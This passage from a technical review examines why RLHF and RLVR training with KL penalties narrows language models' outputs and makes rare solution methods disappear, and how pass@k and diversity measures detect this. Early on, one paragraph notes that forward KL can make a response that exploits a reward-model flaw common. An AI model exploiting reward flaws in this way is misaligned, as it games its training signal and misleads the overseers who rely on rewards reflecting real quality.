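For the same average reward, reverse KL keeps more than twice as much of the rare mode. This happens because forward KL, compared with reverse KL, cuts responses more when their reward is slightly below the best and less when it is far below. If both penalties cut the worst responses by the same factor relative to the best, reverse KL always keeps more of the responses that score in between, where a slightly unpopular skill is likely to be.

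Forward KL also has a weakness, because it can make extremely rare responses common. A response that exploits a flaw in the reward model might have a reference probability of 10⁻¹² and score 1.1 where every other response scores 1.0. At β = 0.05, the best policy under reverse KL gives it a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹². The best policy under forward KL gives it a probability of one half, because halving the probability of everything else adds only 0.69 nats to the KL divergence. A brilliant but very rare proof would benefit in the same way. The formula doesn't distinguish the proof from the exploit, and the penalty was originally meant to guard against flawed rewards.

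In practice, the direction of the KL penalty may matter little when the policy stays near the reference. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems and plotting reward against KL divergence from the reference for several values of β. Penalties in the two directions produced similar curves. The paper tentatively attributes this to the policy not having moved far, since the two divergences are nearly equal close to the reference. Plotting reward against KL divergence also avoids comparing the penalties at equal β, which can be misleading.

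### Rewards learned from preferences

Learned rewards are rarely exactly equal, so the reassuring result for correct answers in RLVR seldom applies to RLHF with a reward model. Reward models usually rest on the assumption that the log-odds of people preferring one response to another equal the difference in reward. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) shows that, under this assumption, the best policy for two responses gives each a probability proportional to π_ref·p^(1/β), where p is the share of people who prefer it. The paper gives typical β values of 0.01 to 0.1, so p is raised to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of people prefer one of two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, the best policy at β = 0.1 gives that response 99.9999% of the time.

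They also imagine a hard geometry problem that can only be solved with coordinates, although 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. If the reference policy uses both methods equally, the formula gives coordinates a probability of 1.7% when β is 0.1, so a hundred attempts would probably include at least one that uses them. At β = 0.01, the odds against coordinates are about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1.

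The exponent 1/β falls as the KL penalty gets stronger, and at β = 1 the preferences enter the formula without any sharpening. It is therefore misleading to summarize the loss of diversity as an effect of the penalty, as Slocum and colleagues do. They also make a more careful argument, which is a good one, that the penalty is the sum of an entropy term that favors varied output and a cross-entropy term that favors responses likely under the reference. A single β sets the weight of both terms, so a developer can't put more weight on variety without also tying the policy more closely to the reference.

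Rare answers also tend to get lower rewards. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found that annotators in preference data systematically favor familiar text, and call this typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that the preference for likelier responses persists among responses matched for correctness. More preference data or a better-fitted reward model would therefore reproduce the bias.

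A small reward bias toward likelier responses can make a rare method much rarer. Suppose the reward includes a bonus of a·log π_ref(y). The tilted distribution then contains π_ref raised to the power 1 + a/β. Consider two equally good methods, each represented by a single response, with reference probabilities of 99% and 1%. If a and β are both 0.01, the power is 2, and odds of 99 to 1 become 9,801 to 1. The rare method's probability falls from 1% to about 0.01%, even though its reward is less than 0.05 lower.

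Even with an unbiased reward, the best policy can fail to reproduce the preferences that the reward model has learned, a problem that Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) examine in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. At β = 1, the policy's odds between two responses are the reference's odds multiplied by the odds that people prefer one to the other. If people are evenly split but the reference's odds are 99 to 1, the policy's odds are also 99 to 1. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, where the policy gives almost no weight to a minority preference because the reference already gave it almost none. Lowering β reduces the reference's influence but also sharpens the majority's advantage, as Slocum and colleagues describe, so no value of β fixes both problems.

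Changing the divergence doesn't fix it either. For any f-divergence that rules out exact deletion, the best policy is

π(y) = π_ref(y)·(f′)⁻¹((r(y) − Λ)/β),

where (f′)⁻¹ is the inverse of the generator's slope and Λ again makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Xiao and colleagues leave Λ out of their version, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) Reverse KL makes the multiplier an exponential and forward KL makes it a reciprocal. In every case it multiplies the reference probability, and so the reference's imbalances carry over.

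It is less clear whether this happens to whole opinions in practice. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that differences in length are the cause, which weakens the evidence. A long response is far less probable than a short one whatever it says, and the same opinion can be worded in many ways, so a response's low probability relative to another doesn't show that the opinion in it is rare.

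They also tried replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus for responses that are plausible under the reference model. At β = 1, this reduced the divergence between the policy's pairwise preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Although the Llama model matched the reward model more closely, its outputs were less varied, with an entropy of 0.79 against 1.05 under the ordinary penalty.

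## Why does training lose more than the best policy would?

If every correct response earns the same reward, the best policy keeps the correct responses in their original proportions, but trained models usually don't. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built problems with several valid solutions and a checker that records which solution each response gives. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on five kinds of problem with three RLVR algorithms, and its correct responses became less varied in 14 of the 15 combinations.

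Training may lose more than the best policy would because the model can't represent that policy, because a rare method stops appearing in the samples used for training, or because the code computes a different penalty from the intended one.

### Can the model represent the target?

With rewards of 1 and 0, the tilted distribution approaches the filtered model (the reference restricted to correct responses) as β goes to zero. If the reference is correct with probability s, the two differ only in that the tilted distribution still gives wrong responses a total share of

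(1 − s)/(1 − s + s·exp(1/β)).

For s = 50% and β = 0.1, that share is 0.005%.

Even so, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that the reverse KL from the tilted distribution to the filtered model is infinite at every β. The filtered model gives wrong responses zero probability, which puts a zero in the denominator of the ratio inside the logarithm. Every ordinary language model π gives wrong responses some probability, so KL(π || filtered model) is infinite for all of them. A model that errs once in a billion samples scores no better than one that errs half the time. This divergence is therefore useless as a training objective, and methods that train toward the filtered model have to use other divergences.

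Ordinary training aims at the tilted distribution instead. If the model can't match it exactly, the objective ranks the policies it can represent, and at small β that ranking depends almost entirely on correctness. Dymetman gives an example with five responses. The reference gives three correct ones 10%, 22% and 18%, and two wrong ones 25% each. One candidate policy keeps the correct responses in their original proportions but is wrong 7% of the time. Another is wrong only 2% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single correct response. Their reverse KL divergences from the reference are 0.44 and 1.22, so the concentrated policy scores higher whenever β is below about 0.064. The filtered model would score higher than both at small β if the model being trained could represent it.

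Reproducing the filtered model may be difficult because a language model writes one token at a time. It would have to multiply each token's reference probability by the factor by which that token changes the chance of a correct ending. On a hard problem, this requires computing the chance of success at every step, which memorizing one correct response does not. Dymetman cites proofs that for some reference models and simple checkers, no model that writes token by token can match the filtered model.

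### A toy with 27 sequences

Dymetman illustrates the problem with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, which is true of 9 of the 27 sequences. The reference is correct about 35% of the time and can look back at both earlier tokens when it chooses the third. The trained policy is a bigram model, which sees only the token just before, so it has forgotten the first token by the time it has to match it. With so few sequences, Dymetman could compute the objective and its gradient exactly, without sampling. Training then gave these policies:

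| β | Entropy | Most probable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

Entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, falls from about 3.1 to 0.04 as the penalty weakens. The filtered model's entropy is about 2.0. At β = 0.2, three sequences hold 97% of the probability, and at β = 0.1 a single sequence does. Eight other randomly generated references showed the same pattern.

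The bigram restriction explains only part of this collapse. In a bigram policy, the last token depends only on the middle token, so a policy that is always correct can pair each middle token with only one first token and can produce at most three of the nine correct sequences. But the restriction doesn't explain the fall from three sequences to one. A bigram policy can produce 000, 111 and 222 in their reference proportions. That policy is also always correct, and it is closer to the reference than a policy that produces only 000, so it has a higher objective value at every β. The last stage of the collapse must therefore happen because gradient ascent fails to find the better policy.

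Dymetman also fitted a bigram policy by minimizing KL(filtered model || π), the forward KL to the filtered model. This policy stays spread out, and its divergence from the filtered model is 1.02, compared with about 6.3 for the collapsed policy. However, it is correct only 39% of the time, barely more than the reference. Dymetman presents it as evidence that the bigram family could do much better than the collapsed policy, which is true if the aim is to resemble the filtered model. The collapsed policy is still the better choice for getting a correct answer in a single attempt.

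### Collapse when the target is within reach

When Dymetman gave the policy access to both earlier tokens, the policy could represent the filtered model, but training at small β still collapsed. Starting from the solution for a moderate β reduced the collapse substantially. The path training takes must therefore matter, even with exact gradients.

A simple model shows why. Suppose the policy stores one adjustable score for each response and makes the response's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Gradient ascent on expected reward then changes each score at the rate

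π(y)·(r(y) − average reward).

Two correct responses have the same reward, but the more probable one gets the larger update. In the earlier example, the reference gives a correct induction proof 49% of the time, a correct counting argument 1% and a wrong proof 50%. If we treat each as a single response and follow this gradient with no penalty until the policy is 99% correct, the counting argument's probability falls from 1% to about 0.2%. Under the filtered model, it would be 2%.

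The KL penalty pushes the probability of the counting argument back up, but its effect on the score is also multiplied by π(y). Per unit of probability, the penalty for making a mode rarer keeps growing as the mode shrinks. Training adjusts scores rather than probabilities, though, and changing the score of a very rare response hardly changes its probability. The push on the score therefore fades as the mode becomes very rare. With exact gradients and unlimited time, the counting argument would recover, since the tilted distribution is the only optimum, but a real run stops long before that.

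Dymetman calls mode collapse at small β a qualitative prediction rather than a formal guarantee. The limits and the infinite divergence are proved, and the toy bigram model shows that collapse can happen. But a large language model is far more flexible, and nobody has shown how much of its narrowing comes from being unable to represent the best policy.

### What happens to a method that training doesn't sample?

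Real training estimates the gradient from only a few responses per problem. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 8 or 16 as typical. A method used in 0.1% of responses has a 0.8% chance of appearing in a group of 8 and a 6.2% chance in a group of 64. Chen and colleagues trained for 20 passes over the data with 8 samples per problem each time, or 160 in all. Even if the method's probability stayed at 0.1% throughout, it would have an 85% chance of never appearing in those 160 samples.

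A method that doesn't appear in the sampled responses earns no reward. The KL penalty doesn't help preserve it either, because the code computes the log-ratio only on those responses. Meanwhile, the correct methods that did appear become more likely.

*Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) describes the same problem at the level of single tokens. Its formula for the expected number of different next tokens when K responses reach the same point is the sum over all tokens of 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the token's probability. Suppose one word decides between induction and counting, and the word that starts a counting argument has a probability of 0.1%. Then 64 responses will contain 1.06 different words at that point on average. Nearly all the responses will use induction, so drawing more samples adds little variety.

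### How chance successes compound

Sampling can also make one method more likely than another that started out equally likely. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 25% of the time, by geometry 25% of the time, and otherwise fails. A group of 8 might contain three algebraic solutions, one geometric solution and four failures. GRPO gives each correct response a score of +1 and each failure −1, so three responses reinforce algebra and only one reinforces geometry. Algebra is then more likely to appear in the next group, where it will probably be reinforced more than geometry again.

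Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, give the expected change in the log-odds of two correct solutions after one update as

η·A⁺·K·(π₁ − π₂),

where η is the learning rate and A⁺ is the score that GRPO gives a correct response. The change is positive whenever the first solution is more probable, so the gap tends to widen. They compare the process to an urn from which someone draws a ball and returns it with another of the same color. The drift stops when every response in a group is correct, because GRPO then has no differences to learn from. By that point, though, one solution may have taken over.

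In one test, a policy had 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, and each run lasted 300 steps. When the three correct outputs started with odds of 4:2:1, the most likely one came to dominate in all five runs. When the three started equally likely, one still came to dominate in every run, but it was one output in three runs and each of the other two in one run.

All these runs had β = 0, so the reverse KL penalty can't have caused the collapse. The penalty would oppose it as long as the policy still samples the minority method. If a method has fallen to a tenth of its reference probability, a penalty in the reward gives each sample of it a bonus of β·ln 10. At β = 0.001 this bonus is 0.0023, compared with a reward of 1 for being correct, so it does little to counter the drift.

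A correct solution can regain probability even after it becomes too rare to appear in the samples, so Lochab and colleagues go slightly too far in calling the collapse irreversible at that point. When training makes wrong responses less likely, an unsampled correct response gets part of the freed probability. A neural network may also make an unsampled method more likely when it learns from a similar one. But the formula shows why recovery is unlikely if each response has its own score.

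Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026), in *SAGE*, attribute more of the loss to the reverse KL penalty, arguing that it keeps training near responses that are common under the reference. They cite an earlier theorem that any correct response above a very low probability threshold after training was already above it before training. This can't be true of the best policy. If the reference is correct 1% of the time, the filtered model makes every correct response 100 times as likely, which can lift many of them over a fixed threshold. The theorem relies on an assumption about what a limited number of samples can detect, so it supports the sampling explanation more than an objection to reverse KL.

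### Does the same thing happen in language models?

Chen and colleagues found a pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model that fits the sampling explanation. Between the 5th and 20th passes over the training data, the model's average accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) on two difficult mathematics benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the average share of problems it could solve at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

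Pass@256 counts any correct response, so narrowing among correct responses can't directly explain that loss. If a model replaces a correct geometric solution with a correct algebraic one, its score on that problem doesn't change. More likely, training removed a method that was redundant on the training problems but was the only one that worked on some test problems. Chen and colleagues' results are consistent with this, but pass@k alone doesn't show which methods disappeared.

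The experiments by d'Aliberti and colleagues are more direct because their checker identifies which solution the model gave. The researchers also stored one correct example of each solution the model had found and trained on all the stored examples equally often. This raised both accuracy and variety, as the sampling explanation predicts, since a solution no longer has to reappear by chance for training to reinforce it. The result isn't conclusive, because training on varied solutions would probably help regardless of what caused the narrowing.

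### How does the code estimate KL?

Even a method that still appears in the samples may not get the intended protection. Training code commonly uses one of two estimators of reverse KL:

- k1 = log(π/π_ref)
- k3 = π_ref/π − 1 + log(π/π_ref)

Both average to reverse KL over the policy's responses. Programmers often prefer k3 because it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample. Suppose counting arguments have fallen from 1% to 0.1% of responses:

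| Estimator | On a counting argument | On any other response | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −2.30 | 0.0090 | 0.0067 |
| k3 | 6.70 | 0.00004 | 0.0067 |

Estimates of the KL divergence can be right on average and still have the wrong gradient, which is what training uses. Changing the policy changes both the log-ratio on each response and how often each response appears. If the code subtracts the estimate from the reward, as in PPO-based RLHF, the gradient includes only the change in how often responses appear. If the code puts the estimate directly in the loss and differentiates it, as in GRPO, the gradient includes only the change in the estimate.

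Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, worked out the gradient for each combination and trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems:

| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Reverse KL | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero | Sometimes unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus a forward-KL term | Partial or complete collapse |
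| k3 in the loss | Similar to forward KL | Stable |

Putting k1 in the loss adds noise but no penalty on average. The counting example helps explain the collapse with k3 in the reward. In that example, k1 in the reward gives each counting argument a bonus of 2.30β, which helps the method recover. With k3, each argument instead receives a deduction of 6.70β, so the penalty discourages the method because it has become rare.

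### Why GRPO's penalty resembles forward KL

GRPO usually puts k3 in the loss, and differentiating k3 weights each sampled response by π_ref/π. A counting argument that has become ten times rarer than under the reference gets ten times the weight, which on average exactly offsets how much less often it is sampled. The pull on it therefore depends on its probability under the reference, as in forward KL. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* proves that for a single choice, the average gradient is that of KL(π_ref || π). This is forward KL, though Tang and Munos call it reverse KL. The paper also shows, in a test with 100 possible outputs, that training with k3 in the loss converges to the forward KL optimum rather than the tilted distribution.

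GRPO's penalty matches forward KL less closely when a model generates many tokens. Shah and colleagues show that the penalty compares the next-token probabilities of the trained policy and the reference model in the forward direction, but only at points in the text that the trained policy reaches. A true forward KL over whole responses would use text generated by the reference model. If the trained policy never starts a counting argument anymore, the penalty does not compare how the two models would continue one.

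On average, forward KL still pulls much harder than reverse KL on a mode that has nearly vanished. In the simple model with one score per response, if counting arguments have fallen from 1% to one in a million, forward KL's average pull on their score is about a thousand times that of reverse KL. But that pull comes from one response in a million, with a weight of 10,000, and 160 samples for a problem have only about a 0.016% chance of including it. Switching to forward KL therefore doesn't restore a mode that has stopped appearing, as long as the samples come from the policy.

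The choice of estimator affects trained models. Shah and colleagues trained the Qwen model at β = 0.05 with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. With k1 in the reward, scores were about 6% higher, in relative terms, on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions outside the training domain. With k3 in the loss, the model had higher entropy and a lower forward KL from the reference. GRPO's usual penalty, k3 in the loss, may therefore preserve more variety but give lower accuracy, although the researchers say the entropy and KL measurements don't explain the difference in scores.

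Papers often describe GRPO as using a reverse KL penalty, but if its code differentiates k3 in the loss, the penalty acts more like forward KL. So if a model loses rare methods under GRPO, even with a large β, that is only weak evidence about what a correctly computed reverse KL penalty would do.

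## How much do trained models lose, and why do ordinary tests miss it?

In most published experiments, trained models give fewer kinds of answer than the models they started from. Many also solve fewer problems when given hundreds of attempts. Standard evaluations rarely show either loss. Suppose a model can solve a problem only by a counting argument, and training cuts that argument from 1% of its samples to 0.1%. Pass@1 on that problem falls by only 0.9 percentage points. If the same happens on 25 of the 500 problems in a benchmark, the average score falls by 0.045 points. That drop would go unnoticed, because a 500-problem benchmark has a sampling error of about 2 points and training often raises pass@1 by much more than that.

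The KL divergence hardly moves either. The cut adds 0.0067 nats to reverse KL on that prompt, while raising the share of correct responses from 50% to 90% on another prompt adds 0.37 nats, about 55 times as much. Repeated sampling does show the loss, provided that k is in the right range:

| Attempts (k) | pass@k with the skill at 1% | pass@k with the skill at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
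| 16 | 15% | 1.6% |
| 256 | 92% | 23% |
| 1,024 | over 99.9% | 64% |
| 4,096 | over 99.9% | 98% |

The gap is widest when k, the number of attempts, is between 100 and 1,000. On average, the model succeeded once per 100 attempts before training and once per 1,000 after. With 4,096 attempts, the loss is almost invisible again.

Developers often watch the entropy of a model's next-token choices for signs of narrowing, but this measure can be misleading. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 in ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that had an unusually long RLVR run, while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. The model had become less certain about each token on average, but its final answers varied less. When a problem has one right answer, less variety is partly an improvement, so answer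 entropy can't settle whether the model has lost skills either.

### Counting problem by problem

A model's average score can stay the same even when the set of problems it solves changes. Wu and colleagues therefore sort problems by whether the starting model, the trained model, both or neither solved them at least once within a fixed number of samples. They count problems that only the starting model solved as support shrinkage, and problems that only the trained model solved as expansion. In one comparison, each model solved 12 problems, but they had only 10 in common.

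Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, make the same argument about facts, since remembering one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They count the questions a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards, then subtract the number expected from guessing. Without this correction, a model that guessed at random on two-option questions both before and after training would appear to have forgotten 25% of them on average.

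Sampling similarly distorts measurements of support shrinkage. If a model solves a problem once in n attempts on average, a run of n samples finds a solution only 63% of the time. Comparing two separate runs of the same unchanged model would therefore show that problem as lost 23% of the time and as gained another 23%. Because a raw count of lost problems exaggerates the damage, it is more useful to subtract the gains from the losses. Losing a problem also doesn't prove that its success rate is zero. After 8,192 failures in a row, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 0.04%.

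Decoding settings can also hide a skill. Several of the studies below sample at a temperature of 0.6, which makes probable tokens even more probable. If a model has a 99% chance of choosing the token that starts a proof by induction and a 1% chance of choosing the one that starts a counting argument, this setting cuts the second chance to 0.05%. Many of the studies also use top-p sampling at 0.95, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 95%. In this example, it removes the counting argument. A modest change in the model can therefore push a method below the cutoff and make it seem to vanish. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists this truncation among the ways that models lose access to rare knowledge they still hold.

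### Scoring stored responses

Another approach is to save responses from the starting model and compute each one's probability under the trained model. If the starting model gives a counting argument 1% of the time, a thousand saved responses will contain about ten, and researchers can score all ten even if the trained model would never write one.

The rare responses have to be scored separately, because the average log-ratio over all the saved responses only estimates forward KL, which also hardly changes.

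Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to single tokens in *LP-SFT*. They take solutions that the starting model wrote for a set of mathematics problems. At each position, they list the other tokens that were among that model's ten most probable and had a probability of at least 5%. An alternative counts as collapsed if the fine-tuned model gives it less than 0.1%. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on general instructions collapsed between 3.7% and 13.3% of the alternatives. The test takes little compute and detects a fiftyfold drop that no accuracy score would show. But some of the alternatives will be synonyms, and the 5% threshold excludes any option that was rare to begin with. The experiment also involved no reinforcement learning.

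Wu and colleagues measured the probability that ProRL and its starting model gave to solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. For problems ProRL had stopped solving, it gave these solutions lower probability than its starting model did in every comparison, and for problems it had started solving, it gave them higher probability. This suggests that the losses and gains are more than sampling noise. However, ProRL also gave lower probability to solutions of problems that neither it nor its starting model could solve, so part of the shift may be a general move away from other models' ways of writing.

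### Preference training and variety

Research on preference training usually starts from a 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues, who found that RLHF made outputs less varied, both among repeated answers to one prompt and across different prompts. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, have since followed the loss stage by stage. They used the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage, and drew 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks. Their main measure is the average difference in meaning between two responses, which they compute from embeddings (numerical representations of a text). The changes below are in percentage points of the original model's variety:

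| Line of models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RLVR | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (writes out its reasoning) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In the first two lines, Think and Instruct, supervised fine-tuning caused the largest loss, before any preference data was used. The Think models learned from the reasoning of only two teacher models, while the Instruct models learned from a wider mix. DPO then removed 23 points from Instruct but only 4 from Think, although the training method was the same, perhaps because Think had little left to lose. These figures are therefore weak evidence of what DPO does in general, and even weaker evidence of what its KL term does.

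On a story-writing task, the Think line's variety of wording, measured by counting distinct phrases, rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The trained models told similar stories in different words, which a reader comparing a few outputs by eye could easily miss.

Embeddings are a rough measure of meaning, though. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how similar pairs of responses were in meaning. Embedding similarity correlated with the ratings at 0.42, compared with 0.61 for a method that matches responses sentence by sentence. Their wider set of 25 measures still supports the general finding. Between 2024 and 2026, successive models became more repetitive on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly.

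Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, which are worth losing. Karouzos and colleagues repeated their comparison using only correct responses. On a set of short programming problems, 38% of the decline in variety remained, so most of it came from losing wrong programs. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the decline remained.

This is only weak evidence about rare skills. A method with a probability of 1% appears in only about 2% of pairs of responses, so deleting it would barely change the average difference between them. The Olmo results show that fairly common alternatives disappear, which makes it likely, but doesn't prove, that rarer ones do too.

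### RLVR with hundreds of attempts

RLVR is easier to study because a program can check thousands of answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their starting models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The mathematics models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and most had gone straight from pretraining to GRPO. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

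A model that tries a problem hundreds of times may hit the right number by accident, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the grade-school problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. The starting model gave valid reasoning at least once for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The starting models also caught up with the trained ones in programming, where guessing is harder because code has to pass a whole set of tests.

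Wu and colleagues went up to 16,384 samples on some tasks and counted problem by problem. These are their totals for five trained models:

| Model | Solved before and after | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2, 1.5B | 2,388 | 175 | 48 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7B | 2,715 | 56 | 28 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 2,685 | 86 | 26 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14B | 2,418 | 23 | 8 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 23 | 16 |

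Losses exceed gains in every row, but most of the losses are small. ProRL lost 7% of the problems that its starting model could solve, and each of the 14-billion-parameter models lost about 1%. The result in the last row could be due to chance.

Losses on a particular task can be larger, and testing with a single attempt can make them look like gains. On leg_counting, a puzzle about the total number of legs in a group of animals, ProRL solved 28% of problems at the first attempt, while its starting model solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts, the starting model reached 40% and ProRL only 30%. ProRL had become so consistent that the extra attempts barely helped it. On a hard graph-coloring task, by contrast, training raised first-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96% with no visible loss, since both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

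The losses can also grow with training. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and tested it on olympiad problems with 256 attempts at each. By step 30, the model failed 22 problems it had solved before training and solved 13 it had previously failed. By step 300, those counts were 61 and 5.

They also trained one 7-billion-parameter model on the same problems in two ways. On Minerva, supervised fine-tuning raised pass@256 from 63% to 67%, while DAPO lowered it to 55%, so the choice of problems can't explain the decline. The comparison isn't quite even, because fine-tuning gives the model worked solutions to copy and DAPO gives it only a score for each attempt.

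Limits on response length complicate all such counts. Some training recipes make responses longer, so a problem can look lost when the trained model only ran out of tokens. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with their starting models on physics and mathematics, with eight attempts per problem. Under limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in pass@1 came from whether the model finished within the limit.

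To avoid this, Yang treats a problem as unsolved only if the model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong. By this count, the net gain from newly solved problems was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, just 3.5% still counted as gains after Yang sampled again or read the solutions. Many apparent losses are probably just as unreliable. Yang also checked 19 cases for decisive steps that the starting model had written and the trained model never did, and found none. But a skill that appears in 1% of attempts has only an 8% chance of showing up in eight, so the study is much better evidence about ordinary competence than about low-probability skills.

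### Lost methods and lost problems

Pass@k can't show that a model has lost one method if the model still solves the problem another way. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) studied such losses with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 − (9 − 5), 4 × 9 − (5 + 7) or (9 − 5) × 7 − 4. Because a program can list every solution, Zhou and Li knew exactly which ones a model had stopped finding.

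They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO and drew 320 samples for each of 150 new puzzles. The comparison starts at step 50, because the untrained model seldom wrote its answers in a valid format:

| Measure | Step 50 | Step 275 |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 5.1% | 28.5% |
| pass@256 | 59.6% | 38.5% |
| Share of all valid solutions found | 33.7% | 11.1% |

Both kinds of loss occurred. At step 275, the model no longer solved 36% of the puzzles it had solved at step 50. On the 58 puzzles it solved at both points, the share of solutions it found fell from 56% to 29%. The narrowing persisted when the researchers changed the temperature, the top-p cutoff and the length limit, so decoding settings don't account for it.

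Zhou and Li give a plainer example from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. One question asks how many cookies someone baked last year, given how many are left now. It can be solved by working backwards from the number left or by setting up an equation. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model worked backwards in 10 of 64 attempts. After RLVR it never did so in 64 attempts, although it still solved the problem. Zhou and Li call the method extinguished, but that is too strong, because none in 64 is compatible with a rate of up to about 4.6%. A fall from 16% to below 5% is still substantial, and it would matter on a problem where only working backwards succeeds.

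### Is the skill erased or only suppressed?

A model that never uses a method may have lost the ability to carry it out, or it may just have stopped starting with it. Zhou and Li tested this by supplying the first number and operation of a valid solution, such as "4 ×", and letting the model continue. At step 275, the model completed a solution with the chosen opening 1.8% of the time on its own and 21.2% of the time when given the opening. At step 50, it did so 11.3% of the time with the same help, so by step 275 the model had become better at finishing these solutions, though less likely to start them.

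The clearest evidence comes from 28 openings that the model used at step 50 but never used in 320 samples at step 275. When given those openings, the later model completed 53% of its attempts and the earlier one 48%. The difference is within the margin of error, so training did no detectable harm to the model's ability to complete attempts that begin this way.

Countdown solutions are very short, so a program-verified opening reveals much of the solution. When the researchers inserted valid openings into the model's failed attempts at puzzles it had lost altogether, it succeeded 17.6% of the time. The number of possible continuations predicted only 4.4%, so the hint alone doesn't explain the recovery. The model also recovered on longer problems, from GSM8K and a harder mathematics set, when the researchers supplied first calculations that the starting model had used and the trained model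 had not. The trained model then reached a correct answer 85% and 71% of the time, respectively.

A suppressed skill can be practically unavailable to a user. Asking the Countdown model for a different method raised the share of solutions found from 11.1% to only 12.5%, which may be chance. Raising the temperature to 1.0 brought the share to 12.7%, with a small loss of accuracy. More sampling didn't solve any of the 33 lost puzzles, even with 2,048 attempts at each. Only supplying the opening made a large difference, and a user who knew the right opening would already have done part of the work.

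Harmon and colleagues similarly warn that a model that now gets a factual question wrong may still have the knowledge without producing it. Karouzos and colleagues found that changing the format doesn't always restore variety. When they made the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning, accuracy fell on hard tasks and the answers stayed as uniform as before.

Suppression is still better than erasure, because the computation behind a rare method can survive training that almost never uses it, and the problem lies in a few early choices. In Zhou and Li's comparison of stored solutions at steps 25 and 275, the probability of the text up to the first operation fell by a factor of about 90 per token, compared with 1.3 for later tokens.

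### When training widens what a model can solve

Training doesn't always narrow what a model can do. On some tasks, including one kind of graph coloring, ProRL kept its advantage at every number of attempts that Wu and colleagues tried. A stronger example is MaxRL, a method introduced in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average of p, the model's success rate on each problem, while MaxRL aims to maximize the average of log p. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so hard problems count for more. With very many samples, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time gets 100 times the weight it would have in ordinary training, compared with about 10 times under GRPO. With few samples, both factors are smaller.

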